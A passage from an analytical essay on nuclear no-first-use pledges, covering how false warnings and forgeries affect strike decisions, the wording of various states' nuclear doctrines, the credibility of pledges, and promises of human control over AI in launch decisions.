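Whether any of these probabilities leads to war depends on what the leader stands to lose. Suppose that peace does no harm, striking first does 40 units of harm whether or not the rival was about to attack, and suffering a first strike does 100. If the chance of attack is 30%, waiting leads to 30 units of harm on average, so it is better than striking, but striking is better if the chance is above 40%.

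Three figures in the table exceed 40%, all in the column without a pledge. A leader who reasoned this way would strike on the original warning, even after a bare denial, but not if they believed the pledge or received good evidence over the hotline. This result depends on the numbers chosen. With a starting probability of 1 in 100, the warning would imply a 91% chance of attack, and a pledge that cut the starting probability tenfold would still leave the chance of attack at 50%.

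Daniel Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), written at the RAND Corporation, a research centre that advised the US military. It is the harm a country would suffer if it struck first divided by the harm it would suffer if it were struck, both measured relative to peace. Ellsberg warned that if the critical risk was low, even highly ambiguous signs of attack, which any warning system produces from time to time, could make a strike seem rational.

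Ellsberg's main remedy was to make forces harder to destroy. If striking first would mean a loss of 90 because the rival's submarines would survive and retaliate, the leader would strike only if the probability of an attack were above 90%, and none of the probabilities in the table would lead to war. In this example, survivable forces protect against a false warning at least as well as the pledge, without requiring the leader to trust a promise. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, similarly argued for forces that did not have to go off "when the lights start flashing".

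Some weapons make matters worse. Ellsberg's example was a plan to put fixed, exposed American missiles in Europe. They would do little to reduce the damage from a well-planned Soviet surprise attack, because Soviet missiles and bombers could destroy them first. But they would make an American first strike more effective, so Soviet leaders would have more reason to expect one and to strike first themselves. A state that pledged no first use while adding such weapons would be increasing the fear of attack that the pledge was meant to reduce.

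### Reciprocal fear

A pledge could also make the rival less likely to attack. Schelling called the underlying problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, a householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but the burglar may shoot first for fear that the householder is about to. The householder knows this, and the burglar knows that the householder knows.

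Schelling found that these fears need not feed on each other. In one version of his model, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and suffering a surprise attack −0.5. Each side also has some known chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake. If that chance is 20% for both, both calculate that waiting is still better, and knowing that the other side is worried gives neither any more reason to attack. If the chance rises above 50% for either side, the other has reason to strike first, and both then attack, with no gradual spiral between the two outcomes.

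Rivals' fears of attack build on each other if people act out of nervousness or rely on imperfect warning systems. Schelling's example is a system that may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse. Unless the equipment improves, reducing one error usually increases the other. A government that becomes more afraid of attack will accept more false alarms to avoid missing a real attack. This makes it more dangerous to its rival, which then has reason to do the same. If each side raises its readiness to fire by half of any increase in the other's, an initial rise of 1 point on one side grows to about 1.3 points and levels off. If each side responds with a larger increase than the one it sees, readiness keeps rising on both sides.

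An American no-first-use pledge could reverse some of this if Russia believed it. Russian officers who were less afraid of an American attack could demand better evidence before reacting to a warning. The United States would then have less to fear from a Russian mistake, so an American president could reasonably be more skeptical of a warning of Russian missiles. The pledge would indirectly help the United States even if Russia promised nothing in return.

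Some historical evidence supports the idea that Soviet decisions depended on fear of this kind. Davis (2020) reports that Soviet leaders doubted a surprise attack would come out of nowhere but were prepared to pre-empt an American attack they thought was imminent. This is compatible with Podvig's account that they rejected launch on warning, since pre-emption would come before any American missile was launched. But it does not show that a pledge would have reassured them, and the size of any such effect is unknown.

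Reciprocal fear also makes a hotline conversation more valuable than one would expect from the 47% figure. Two governments that would each attack only because they feared the other both want reassurance. Schelling notes that if the householder and the burglar could talk and check that they understood each other, they could agree not to shoot, and neither would have a reason to cheat. This assumes that each already knows the other probably does not want to shoot, and governments in a severe crisis may doubt that about each other.

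The two sides would often do even better if they agreed to make their warning systems less sensitive. Schelling thought such an agreement would be hard to enforce because it would depend on how long each side would wait in an emergency to be sure a warning was genuine, and the other side could not observe that in advance.

### Where the reasoning can fail

A pledge changes none of these numbers if the rival does not believe it. Whether the rival believes it depends largely on the pledging state's forces and plans.

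A false pledge that the rival does believe is more dangerous, because it makes a real attack easier to miss. A government planning a surprise attack would have good reason to promise not to strike first. Suppose its plans raised the true probability of attack, before any warning, to 1 in 100, while the other side believed its promise and put the probability at 1 in 10,000. After a warning, the true chance of attack would be 91%, but the victim would estimate it at 9% and wait. On the figures used above, the expected loss from waiting would be 91, against 40 from striking. The opposite mistake is to disbelieve a sincere pledge and strike, for a loss of 40, when the expected loss from waiting was only 9. Chaudhry and Klein consider only the benefit of doubting false intelligence, not the danger of doubting a true warning.

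Officials have misread true signs before. In December 1941, the Japanese fleet kept radio silence on its way to Pearl Harbor. Blum and Paté-Cornell calculate that the silence carried considerable information, which American analysts misinterpreted. They also find that the possible attacks were each fairly unlikely, but the consequences were serious enough that this kind of analysis might have helped the people in charge. A low probability is therefore not enough reason to ignore a warning, and officials who believe a pledge would still need to prepare for it to be false.

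Russian and Chinese officers may be especially reluctant to take that risk. Wehsener and colleagues report that the Chinese military has worried about an undetected stealth attack since the Sino-Soviet split, and that Russia's military fears missing a real attack as well as mistaking a false alarm for one. Forces that could survive a first strike would ease the fear of missing an attack, and so make it safer to believe a promise.

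Another weakness is that several sources may share one error. Analysts can multiply the likelihood ratios of different pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent, meaning that a mistake in one does not make a mistake in another more likely. Two independent warnings, each with a ratio of 990, would raise the chance of attack from 1 in 1,000 to 99.9%. With the pledge, they would still raise it to 99%. But if the same forger or faulty program produced both warnings, the second adds no evidence, and the correct figures remain 50% without the pledge and 9% with it. The forgeries in the earlier NATO illustration could lead analysts to treat related warnings as independent, and a believed pledge would do very little to correct that mistake.

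Adding more decision-makers has the same limitation. In *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, Aambø (2026) simulated a four-member alliance voting on whether to retaliate, and compared how well different voting rules separated real attacks from false alarms. Rules that left the decision to a single member did worst, which is a concern for countries where one leader decides. But the simulation assumes that members judge independently, which Aambø concedes is highly unlikely because allies share intelligence and influence one another.

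Leaders are also unlikely to calculate like this. Chatham House's *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (2022) argues that people in a crisis take mental shortcuts and often decide by intuition. Official procedures can also push them towards launching. General Lee Butler, a former commander of American strategic forces, said that planners had built a process that "powerfully biased" the president towards launching before the first enemy warhead arrived (quoted in Blair 2014). Schelling writes that a hurried decision may depend on who happens to be present and which studies the staff have finished.

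Barrett and colleagues found no historical case that showed how leaders would react to a convincing false alarm during a US–Russian crisis. They therefore treated every probability of a launch, from 0 to 1, as equally likely.

The arithmetic is probably more useful to the people who write the procedures in advance. They could require analysts to trace reports to their origin before counting them as separate evidence, and to tell the president how often the system has been wrong. They could also agree with a rival on what evidence each side would offer in a scare, so that an innocent government would not have to decide this during the call.

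## Choosing what to promise

A government that wants its rivals not to expect a nuclear attack can choose among several promises. These promises sound alike, but they permit different actions and give a rival's analysts different reasons to doubt a forged or mistaken report.

The differences are easiest to see in a hard case. Suppose that during a conventional war, an AI-enabled cyber attack disables part of a country's missile-warning network. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon, but the country's leaders can no longer tell whether missiles are coming, and they suspect a nuclear attack may follow. Could they respond with nuclear weapons without breaking their promise? The answer would be the same if the attacker had bombed the network's ground stations instead.

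| Promise | What it rules out | Does it permit a nuclear response to the cyber attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional no first use | Any nuclear use before an adversary's | No |
| Mutual no-first-use treaty | First use against another member of the treaty | Not against a member, but yes against a state outside the treaty |
| Sole purpose | Any role for nuclear weapons except deterring or answering nuclear attack | Probably not, though leaders could argue otherwise |
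| Assurance to non-nuclear states | Nuclear use or threats against states without nuclear weapons, often with conditions | Yes, if the attacker has nuclear weapons |
| Calculated ambiguity | Very little | Yes |
| Human control | A launch that no person has decided on | Yes, if a person decides |

### What each wording permits

The simplest promise is an unconditional no-first-use pledge. It forbids a nuclear response to the cyber attack, however much damage the attack does, and a pre-emptive nuclear strike on missiles that a rival seems about to launch. The pledge would be very hard to keep in this case, because leaders who have lost their warning sensors may fear losing their weapons next. It would be easier to keep for a state whose submarines could retaliate even if it had no warning of an attack.

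The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024) proposes elements of a mutual treaty for the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against another party. The treaty would have no end date and allow no reservations, but a party could withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The proposed elements don't include inspections or a notice period for withdrawal, whereas the NPT requires three months' notice. Unless negotiators added a notice period, a government that had suffered the cyber attack could withdraw and use nuclear weapons on the same day.

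The promise would apply only to use "against another State Party". India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea would be outside the treaty, so the promise would not stop the United States from using nuclear weapons first against North Korea. Allies are a harder problem, because the United States promises to protect them with its nuclear weapons, a policy called extended deterrence. Read literally, the treaty would not forbid a Russian nuclear attack on Poland, which would not be a party, but it would forbid an American nuclear response, because that would be the first nuclear use against a party. China presumably doesn't intend this. It also wants a separate treaty to protect non-nuclear states, but that would not settle whether the United States could respond. Drafters could solve this by explicitly permitting a nuclear response to nuclear use against an ally.

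A sole-purpose statement describes what nuclear weapons are for. The Arms Control Association's *New Nuclear Posture Review Sends Mixed Signals* quotes Joe Biden, who wrote in 2020 that the American arsenal should exist only for "deterring—and, if necessary, retaliating against—a nuclear attack". This seems to rule out a nuclear response to a cyber attack. But a president who believed that the cyber attack was the start of a nuclear one might argue that an immediate nuclear strike still served the stated purpose. A no-first-use pledge leaves much less room for that argument.

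Assurances to non-nuclear states would not restrict a response against Russia or China. The American version, in the Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review*, covers NPT members without nuclear weapons that comply with their non-proliferation obligations. It rules out nuclear threats as well as nuclear use, whereas a no-first-use pledge alone does not rule out threats. However, the Pentagon reserved the right to adjust the assurance as technologies for "non-nuclear strategic attack" develop and spread. AI-enabled cyber attacks are an obvious candidate, so a non-nuclear state that launched one could not be sure the assurance would still protect it.

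Calculated ambiguity leaves nuclear use possible, and the 2018 review comes close to describing this case. It says the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include non-nuclear attacks on American or allied nuclear forces, their command and control, or their warning systems.

This makes some forgeries more believable. Suppose the cyber attack on the American network is real, and a forger then releases a fake order preparing American nuclear forces to respond. Chinese analysts would find the order consistent with published American policy, whereas it would contradict a no-first-use pledge if the United States had made one.

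A good argument on the other side is that the threat of a nuclear response may deter attacks on warning systems, so governments would less often have to guess what was happening while those systems were impaired. But the threat deters only attackers who expect to be identified, and the victim may struggle to tell a cyber attack from a software fault or to establish who was responsible. A state that wants exceptions to its pledge should probably prefer events that leave clear physical evidence, which attacks on computer networks often do not.

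### States that have promised no first use

China made its pledge on 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test. It promised not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances", and never to use or threaten to use them against non-nuclear states. China's *Security assurances* (2024), a working paper for NPT members, repeats both promises. Chinese strategists debated adding conditions between 2000 and 2006, after American bombs had hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but decided against it. The wording therefore forbids a nuclear response to the cyber attack, though many American analysts doubt China would keep its word in that case.

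China sent the other four NPT nuclear powers a draft no-first-use treaty in 1994, and it submitted the 2024 elements hoping that the 2026 NPT review conference would take them up. China and Russia have already agreed, in their 2001 friendship treaty, not to use nuclear weapons first against each other.

The latest call came on 16 October 2026, when China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, addressed the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. According to *中国裁军大使：核武器用不得 核战争打不得* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the state news agency Xinhua, Li urged nuclear-armed states to give up first-use policies and to negotiate a mutual no-first-use treaty as soon as possible, along with a binding instrument to protect non-nuclear states. Xinhua's English report, *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026), includes the criticism of first use but omits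 the call for a treaty, so people who follow the subject in English could easily have missed it.

In a reply to critics the same day, Li said that China's no-first-use policy had not changed and would not change. Xinhua's *中国裁军大使：反对一些国家歪曲抹黑中国核政策* (2026) also reports that Li rejected three-way disarmament talks with the United States and Russia as unfair and unworkable at this stage, because China's forces are much smaller. Li argued that openness about intentions matters more at present than openness about weapons, and that the pledge itself makes China's intentions clear. This argument suits China because it is expanding its arsenal, and some analysts suspect that China promotes the treaty partly to distract from the expansion. Pacific Forum (2025), a research institute in Hawaii, also doubts that the proposal will achieve much. The proposal could still be worth testing, since negotiators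 could ask China to accept the inspections and notice period that its draft lacks.

India pledged no first use after its 1998 nuclear tests. Its official doctrine, adopted in January 2003, added an exception that allows a nuclear response to a major biological or chemical attack. The exception does not cover cyber attacks, so India's wording, like China's, forbids a nuclear response in the test case. But if Indian leaders believed fake evidence of a major chemical attack on Indian troops, the exception would permit them to use nuclear weapons, even if the evidence showed no nuclear attack.

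Indian officials have sometimes described the country's no-first-use pledge inconsistently. In a 2010 speech, the national security adviser, Shivshankar Menon, referred to "no first use against non-nuclear weapon states". Taken literally, this would have excluded China and Pakistan from the pledge, although some people think it was a mistake in the text. In 2016 the defence minister, Manohar Parrikar, asked why India should bind itself, but said this was his personal opinion. Rajnath Singh, a later defence minister, said in 2019 that future policy would depend on circumstances. The foreign ministry reaffirmed the pledge at the United Nations in September 2025, and it remains India's policy.

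The Soviet no-first-use pledge is the main example of one that did not last. In 1982, the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, read out Leonid Brezhnev's promise at the United Nations that the country would not be the first to use nuclear weapons. The Warsaw Pact then had more conventional forces in Europe than NATO, which planned to use nuclear weapons first if it had to. Russia inherited a much weaker army and withdrew the pledge in 1993. By 2000, its doctrine allowed nuclear use in response to large-scale conventional aggression. A state gives up much less by pledging no first use when it expects to win, or at least survive, a conventional war, so a change in the military balance can be a warning that a pledge may not last.

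### States that keep the option

Vladimir Putin approved Russia's current nuclear doctrine, the Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), on 19 November 2024. It permits nuclear use in response to nuclear weapons, other weapons of mass destruction, or conventional aggression that creates a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. The 2020 version permitted nuclear use in response to a conventional attack only if the attack threatened "the very existence of the state", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*.

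TRT World's *What is new about Russia's 'new nuclear doctrine'?* (2024) lists attacks on critical infrastructure among the conditions for nuclear use. A missile-warning network would presumably qualify, so the doctrine probably permits a Russian nuclear response in the test case. Russian leaders would also have to decide what counts as a "critical threat", and outsiders cannot know in advance what they would decide.

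American presidents of both parties have considered narrower promises and declined to make them. Barack Obama's 2010 review did not adopt sole purpose but promised to work towards conditions in which it would be safe, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biden Nuclear Posture Review*. The 2018 review, under Donald Trump, rejected no first use and said that deterring nuclear attack was not the arsenal's only purpose. Both reviews confined nuclear use to extreme circumstances, but NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, points out that they differ dramatically in what counts as extreme. The 2018 review added the passage about attacks on infrastructure, command and warning systems.

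Biden did not carry out the idea from 2020. In 2022, his administration studied no first use and sole purpose and concluded that either would create "an unacceptable level of risk", because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic damage. The Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* infers that cyber attacks might be among the "high consequence, strategic-level attacks" that nuclear weapons would still have to deter. The administration kept sole purpose as a goal, but its policy on the test case seems to have been much the same as Trump's.

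The second Trump administration has gone back to the 2018 wording. In March 2026, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that there would be no new posture review and that the declaratory policy from Trump's first term was "very good" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*). On 5 August 2026, he told a Strategic Command conference in Omaha that there was "nothing to improve on what we've said on extreme circumstances" (Department of War, *Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby*, 2026). The Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026) had also advised keeping a first-use option, on the grounds that flexible forces help to deter aggression and manage escalation.

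The nuclear forces behind the wording may change more than the wording itself. Colby told the conference that a current review would look for limited nuclear options that leaders could plausibly use in a regional war. Liang (2026), in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, thinks this probably means more types of short-range, lower-yield weapons, and notes that officials gave little indication of whether these would be meant for starting a nuclear exchange or responding to one. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, said these weapons would make adversaries less willing to consider regional nuclear use.

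NBC News also reported that the review would put less emphasis on destroying enemy nuclear forces, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). If so, Chinese officers might have less reason to fear a disarming strike but more reason to believe a report of a small nuclear attack on Chinese troops, so the net effect on false alarms is hard to predict. A pledge could reduce the fear of a small attack, but the administration isn't offering one.

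France has never adopted no first use, and in 2026 it gave its nuclear forces a larger European role. Emmanuel Macron announced "forward deterrence" and the first increase in French warheads since 1992 in a speech at the Île Longue submarine base on 2 March, according to CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech*. OSW's *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026) reports that allies would join French nuclear exercises and that aircraft from France's strategic forces would deploy temporarily to seven countries, including Poland and Germany. Chatham House's *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) explains that France would keep sole command and control.

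The speech was mainly about reassuring allies, but the arrival of French strategic aircraft in Poland could give forgers a real event to build on, as the bombers did in the earlier NATO illustration. A French no-first-use pledge might make such forgeries less convincing, but it might also worry the allies Macron wants to reassure if they fear a conventional invasion more than a nuclear strike.

The United Kingdom is deliberately vague about when, how and on what scale it would use nuclear weapons. Pakistan has refused to pledge no first use, largely because India has stronger conventional forces. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. It has promised only that it would not be the first to "introduce" them into the Middle East, and it is unclear what that means for their use. North Korea has sometimes promised not to strike pre-emptively, but its 2022 law on nuclear forces allows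 nuclear use in response to non-nuclear attacks and orders an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. This is probably the most dangerous of the published policies in the test case, since a computer fault that looked like an attack might be enough to trigger a nuclear strike.

### What the nuclear powers have agreed together

The 2026 NPT review conference did not fulfil China's hope. After four weeks of talks, it ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*). No first use does not seem to have been the cause. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes the failure to references to Iran's nuclear programme that the United States insisted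 on including. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, describe a wider set of disputes among a handful of states. The eight-page draft mostly reaffirmed commitments from earlier conferences, so adopting it would probably have done little to advance a mutual no-first-use treaty.

Six months later, Xi Jinping, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration dated 19 November (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). The last of its four points reaffirms that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and commits the three countries to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. It does not mention no first use or AI, and it does not specify when the dialogue will start, who will take part or what they will discuss.

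The statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" does not rule out first use. The leaders of all five NPT nuclear powers endorsed it in January 2022, and the Biden administration repeated it later that year in the same Nuclear Posture Review that rejected no first use. A government can believe that nobody would win a nuclear war and still threaten to start one in the hope of deterring a conventional invasion.

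The commitment to talk is more useful. New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American strategic forces, had expired in February, and in August a Russian official had said that the two countries were not in contact on nuclear arms control or strategic stability. Li had rejected three-way disarmament talks in October, but a dialogue about risks need not involve cuts to China's arsenal, which may be why Xi could accept it. The dialogue is also an obvious place to raise no first use and crisis communication, though the declaration does not commit anyone to either.

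### Why human control is a different promise

The best-known joint statement on AI and nuclear weapons came from Biden and Xi's meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). According to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the two countries had never made this statement before, and an official Chinese summary echoed it. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that Sullivan also said neither country had seemed about to hand control to AI. The statement therefore confirmed existing practice, which probably made it easier to agree on.

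The statement does not define human control, so it is unclear whether a person must have time to check the evidence or whether pressing a button on a computer's recommendation would be enough. It also leaves out first use, verification, and AI used for early warning, intelligence analysis and military advice. It would therefore permit a launch that resulted from forged material, faulty analysis or escalatory advice, as long as a person ordered it.

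It also has little legal weight. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow AI launch decisions but have not formally committed to renouncing them. Jensen and colleagues are more generous, counting seven governments with some commitment on paper, mainly because they don't require it to be binding. The Rome Declaration, issued in July 2026 by Nobel laureates and other experts convened by the Vatican, affirms that an automated system should never make the final launch decision. It also calls for a treaty against "reckless" uses of AI in nuclear operations and for reviews to find weaknesses in nuclear forces, but it doesn't bind any government.

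Promises of human control and no first use prevent different errors. A rule requiring a human decision would stop software that mistook sunlight for missiles from launching a response by itself, provided the military had built its systems to follow the rule. A no-first-use pledge would not help in that case, because no leader would have chosen to break it. But if a president losing a conventional war ordered a nuclear strike, perhaps on an AI model's advice, the order would break a no-first-use pledge but not a promise of human control. A state that wanted to rule out both kinds of launch would have to make both promises.

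Even together, the two would not stop a president from launching on a false warning. To address this, a government could promise not to use nuclear weapons until one had exploded on its own territory, on an ally's or on its forces. This would also settle the test case, since a failed sensor is not an explosion. The promise would be much riskier for a state that relies on missiles in silos than for one that relies on submarines. Soviet procedure in 1983 came close to this rule, but Brezhnev's 1982 pledge had not included it.

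## Making a promise believable

Rivals have usually doubted no-first-use pledges. Measures that might persuade them, such as keeping warheads in storage, require far greater sacrifices than a speech at the United Nations.

### Whether rivals have believed earlier pledges

*When Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Talmadge, Narang and Michelini, 2024) provides the most direct evidence. It examines how adversaries perceived the pledges of the Soviet Union, China and India. It starts from the idea of a costly signal, one that a dishonest sender would lose too much by sending. A state risks little by making a pledge alone, so a careful rival should learn little from it.

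They found that adversaries believed a pledge only if relations were already fairly good, or if the pledging state's military had no ability to use nuclear weapons first against them. Both conditions are rare. More often, relations were hostile and the state had at least a latent ability to strike first, so its adversaries distrusted the pledge and assumed first use remained possible. In the summary of a seminar on the work, Talmadge argued that a rival's estimate of the risk of first use depends on political and military conditions that exist whether or not the state has made a formal pledge.

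This is a problem for Chaudhry and Klein's proposal, because a pledge would be least credible between hostile states, where a forged order is most likely to cause alarm. Friendly states might believe each other's pledges, but they have less need of them. The second condition is also harder to meet than it sounds, because a missile that can retaliate can usually be fired first as well.

The Soviet case suggests that the doubters were sometimes right. Soviet military leaders secretly kept their existing doctrine after Brezhnev's 1982 pledge, according to Gural's *Declaratory Policy and Nuclear Competition*, a short essay on a university website.

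Three countries are not many, and a rival that distrusts a pledge might still slightly lower its estimate of the probability of an attack. But a slight reduction barely changes the chance that a warning is genuine. In the earlier example, a believed pledge cut the starting probability tenfold, which reduced that chance from 50% to 9%. If the rival cut its estimate by only 10%, the chance would fall from 50% to 47%.

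In one survey experiment, researchers told British parliamentarians and American and British government employees about different levels of public support for nuclear strikes. Public support strongly affected how credible the participants found another country's nuclear threats. The experiment didn't test promises, but if officials judge them in the same way, a pledge with broad support at home may be more convincing than one that the next president is likely to withdraw.

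### How Washington and Beijing read each other

China has repeated its no-first-use pledge for more than sixty years, and American officials remain dismissive of it. Admiral Charles Richard, then the head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2020 that he "could drive a truck through" it. Mount (2024) writes in *No First Use Can Still Help to Reduce US-China Nuclear Risks* that the pledge has no practical effect on American military planning for a war over Taiwan, Korea or the South China Sea. Mount expects that an American pledge would have just as little effect on Chinese plans.

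Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, tries to explain the distrust in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (2026). Zhao writes that mainstream Chinese analysts judge how aggressive a nuclear strategy is by whether the state would use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats and whether it hopes to win a nuclear war. American policy looks aggressive to them on both counts. Successive posture reviews have given nuclear weapons a role against non-nuclear attacks, and American strategists pursue "damage limitation", which means weakening an enemy's ability to retaliate. American officials consider this a sensible precaution, but to Chinese analysts it looks like preparation for a first strike.

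American strategists tend to assume that China, like any other nuclear power, would threaten nuclear escalation if it were losing a conventional war, whatever it had promised beforehand. China has not explained why it is expanding its arsenal, which makes this assumption easier to hold.

*The Risks of Getting Russian and Chinese Nuclear Strategy Wrong*, an article by Fiona Cunningham and Kristin Ven Bruusgaard republished by Homeland Security News Wire, describes two habits that lead analysts to misread a rival's nuclear strategy. Analysts may assume that the rival would use nuclear weapons in the same circumstances as their own country, or they may look at everything the rival's weapons could do and assume the worst. A promise is unlikely to change the mind of an analyst with either habit.

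Zhao's earlier Foreign Affairs article, *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* (2026), argues that neither country relies on nuclear first use. Chinese strategists think their conventional forces are overtaking American ones in East Asia, and they expect the United States to keep its nuclear advantage, so starting a nuclear exchange would play to American strengths. But for the same reasons, they fear that the United States will use nuclear weapons to make up for its conventional weakness.

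Chinese analysts have some grounds for doubting an American no-first-use pledge. Mount cites a 2018 article in which Elbridge Colby, now the Pentagon's policy chief, argued that a limited nuclear strike on forces crossing the Taiwan Strait might be preferable to Chinese control of Taiwan. If the administration announced a pledge, Chinese analysts would probably give that article more weight than the announcement.

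American officials also worry about loopholes. Zhao lists wartime actions that China might claim were not first use, including a nuclear test, a demonstration shot over the ocean, and a high-altitude explosion that disabled military equipment without killing anyone. Drafters could close these loopholes by defining first use as any nuclear explosion outside peacetime testing, but that would not address the larger fear that China would abandon the pledge under pressure.

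Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture*, assesses China's pledge more favourably. She looked for five signs that China might be abandoning it and found evidence of two. China has put some forces on higher alert, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2024 that China had fitted about 24 warheads to missiles. She found no consistent evidence of exercises that involve striking first, official statements that omit the pledge, or growing support among Chinese writers for dropping it.

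The two signs she did find are weak evidence, because a state that wanted only to retaliate faster would make the same changes. The exercises are more informative, because China's missile forces practise launching as if an enemy had already struck, including in areas contaminated by radiation. A force that trained this way could still strike first, but it would be odd for a state planning a first strike never to rehearse one. Cheng concludes that China still appears to follow its pledge, though its leaders would probably consider abandoning it if they faced an existential threat. That seems about right, and it implies that the pledge is least dependable in a war that poses such a threat, which is when it would matter most.

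A government that makes a pledge should repeat it in the same words in every relevant document, because rivals will look for meaning in any omission. Cheng gives the example of a 2013 Chinese defence white paper that did not mention no first use. Foreign analysts took this as a possible change of policy, and a retired Chinese general had to explain that the paper simply had a different format.

### What could back the words

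If rivals judge a state by its forces, the state can try to change its forces. The options vary a good deal in cost and in how much an outsider could check.

| Measure | Main cost | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Storing warheads apart from missiles | Slower retaliation, and storage sites that an enemy could destroy | Satellites can watch traffic at storage sites, but only inspectors could confirm that a missile has no warhead |
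| Lowering alert | Missiles in silos become more exposed to surprise attack | Some visible activity, but not how quickly crews could launch |
| Giving up forces suited to a first strike | Less ability to destroy enemy weapons, and fewer limited options | Numbers and types of missile, though not always which ones are nuclear |
| Changing war plans | Fewer prepared options if conventional defence fails | Very little, apart from exercises |
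| Limiting launch authority by law | Possible delay, and disputes over who may give the order | The text of the law, but not whether leaders would obey it in an emergency |

China is the best example of storing warheads separately from missiles. For decades, it kept its warheads at central sites, and missile units had to collect and fit them before a launch. This slowed retaliation and made the force easier to destroy, which is why Mount calls it a costly signal. Carnegie Endowment (2015) said China was believed to retaliate only days, or even a week, after being struck.

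Separate storage also makes forged orders easier to discount. Suppose American analysts received a convincing fake recording of a Chinese general ordering a nuclear attack within the hour. If the general's warheads were all in storage, and satellites showed no traffic at the storage sites, the order would be very hard to carry out. The analysts could check the sites instead of relying on China's promise. American officials believe that China now keeps part of its force at higher readiness, which weakens this reassurance.

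Storing warheads apart from the missiles and bombers that carry them is dangerous if the arrangement breaks down in a crisis. A government that moved its warheads out of storage to protect them would look as though it were preparing to attack, and a forger could cause alarm by faking satellite images of such a move. Submarines are the safest place for a retaliatory force, but they could not retaliate from the sea if their warheads were ashore. A state would therefore find it easier to separate only the warheads for its bombers and land-based missiles and keep its submarines armed, so rivals would still have reason to fear the submarines.

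Lower alert has a similar weakness, because a state can usually reverse it faster than a rival can detect the change. But a state can lower alert without giving up much military capability. American bombers have not stood on routine nuclear alert since 1991, and the United States has relied on its submarines and land-based missiles for prompt retaliation.

A state could instead give up weapons that are mainly useful for striking first, especially large numbers of accurate missiles that could destroy a rival's silos. This comes closest to meeting the second condition Talmadge and colleagues identified. Missile defences matter too, since a first strike is more attractive if defences might stop the rival's few surviving missiles. President Trump's "Golden Dome" plan, announced in January 2025 and described by Perry World House, would expand American air and missile defences, which may make an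 American pledge harder for Chinese officers to believe.

According to the Atlantic Council's *Deterrence in a two-peer world requires prudence*, American strategy has long required both the ability to attack enemy nuclear forces and a range of limited responses if a rival escalates. The United States would lose much of both if its forces could not strike first. A pledge that covered only one region, such as Taiwan, would be hard to believe because, as Mount points out, the United States would still keep first-use forces for other wars.

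Under Zhao's more modest proposal, the United States would limit the tactical nuclear weapons it deploys in Asia, and China would accept similar limits on its short-range nuclear forces. These are the weapons each side most expects the other to use first in a regional war, so even a small agreement could reduce the fear of first use. Checking compliance would be hard, because China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and China does not reveal how many have nuclear roles. Zhao suggests starting with talks about what each side would need to see to believe the other.

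Mount thinks it may be easier for the United States to "do" no first use than to declare it. A president could tell planners that American force requirements should not depend on pre-emptive strikes, or that limited nuclear use is not an effective substitute for stronger conventional forces. A president could also adopt a rule that Jeffrey Lewis and Scott Sagan proposed in 2016, that the United States would not consider using nuclear weapons for any objective it expected to achieve by other means. Congress and allies would oppose such guidance less because it would be less visible than a public pledge.

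Secret guidance would do little for the Future of Life Institute's proposal. It might make an American president less likely to use nuclear weapons first, which is valuable, but Chinese officers who did not know about it would have no more reason to doubt a forged American order. The United States would have to show them some of the changes, perhaps by altering exercises that China can observe.

Legal limits on launch authority are easier to see. In 2021, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Adam Smith introduced a bill to make no first use American policy. Another bill, from Edward Markey and Ted Lieu, would forbid a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. A law would be harder to reverse than a speech, and foreign governments could read it, but they could not be sure that a president and a general would follow it with only minutes to decide.

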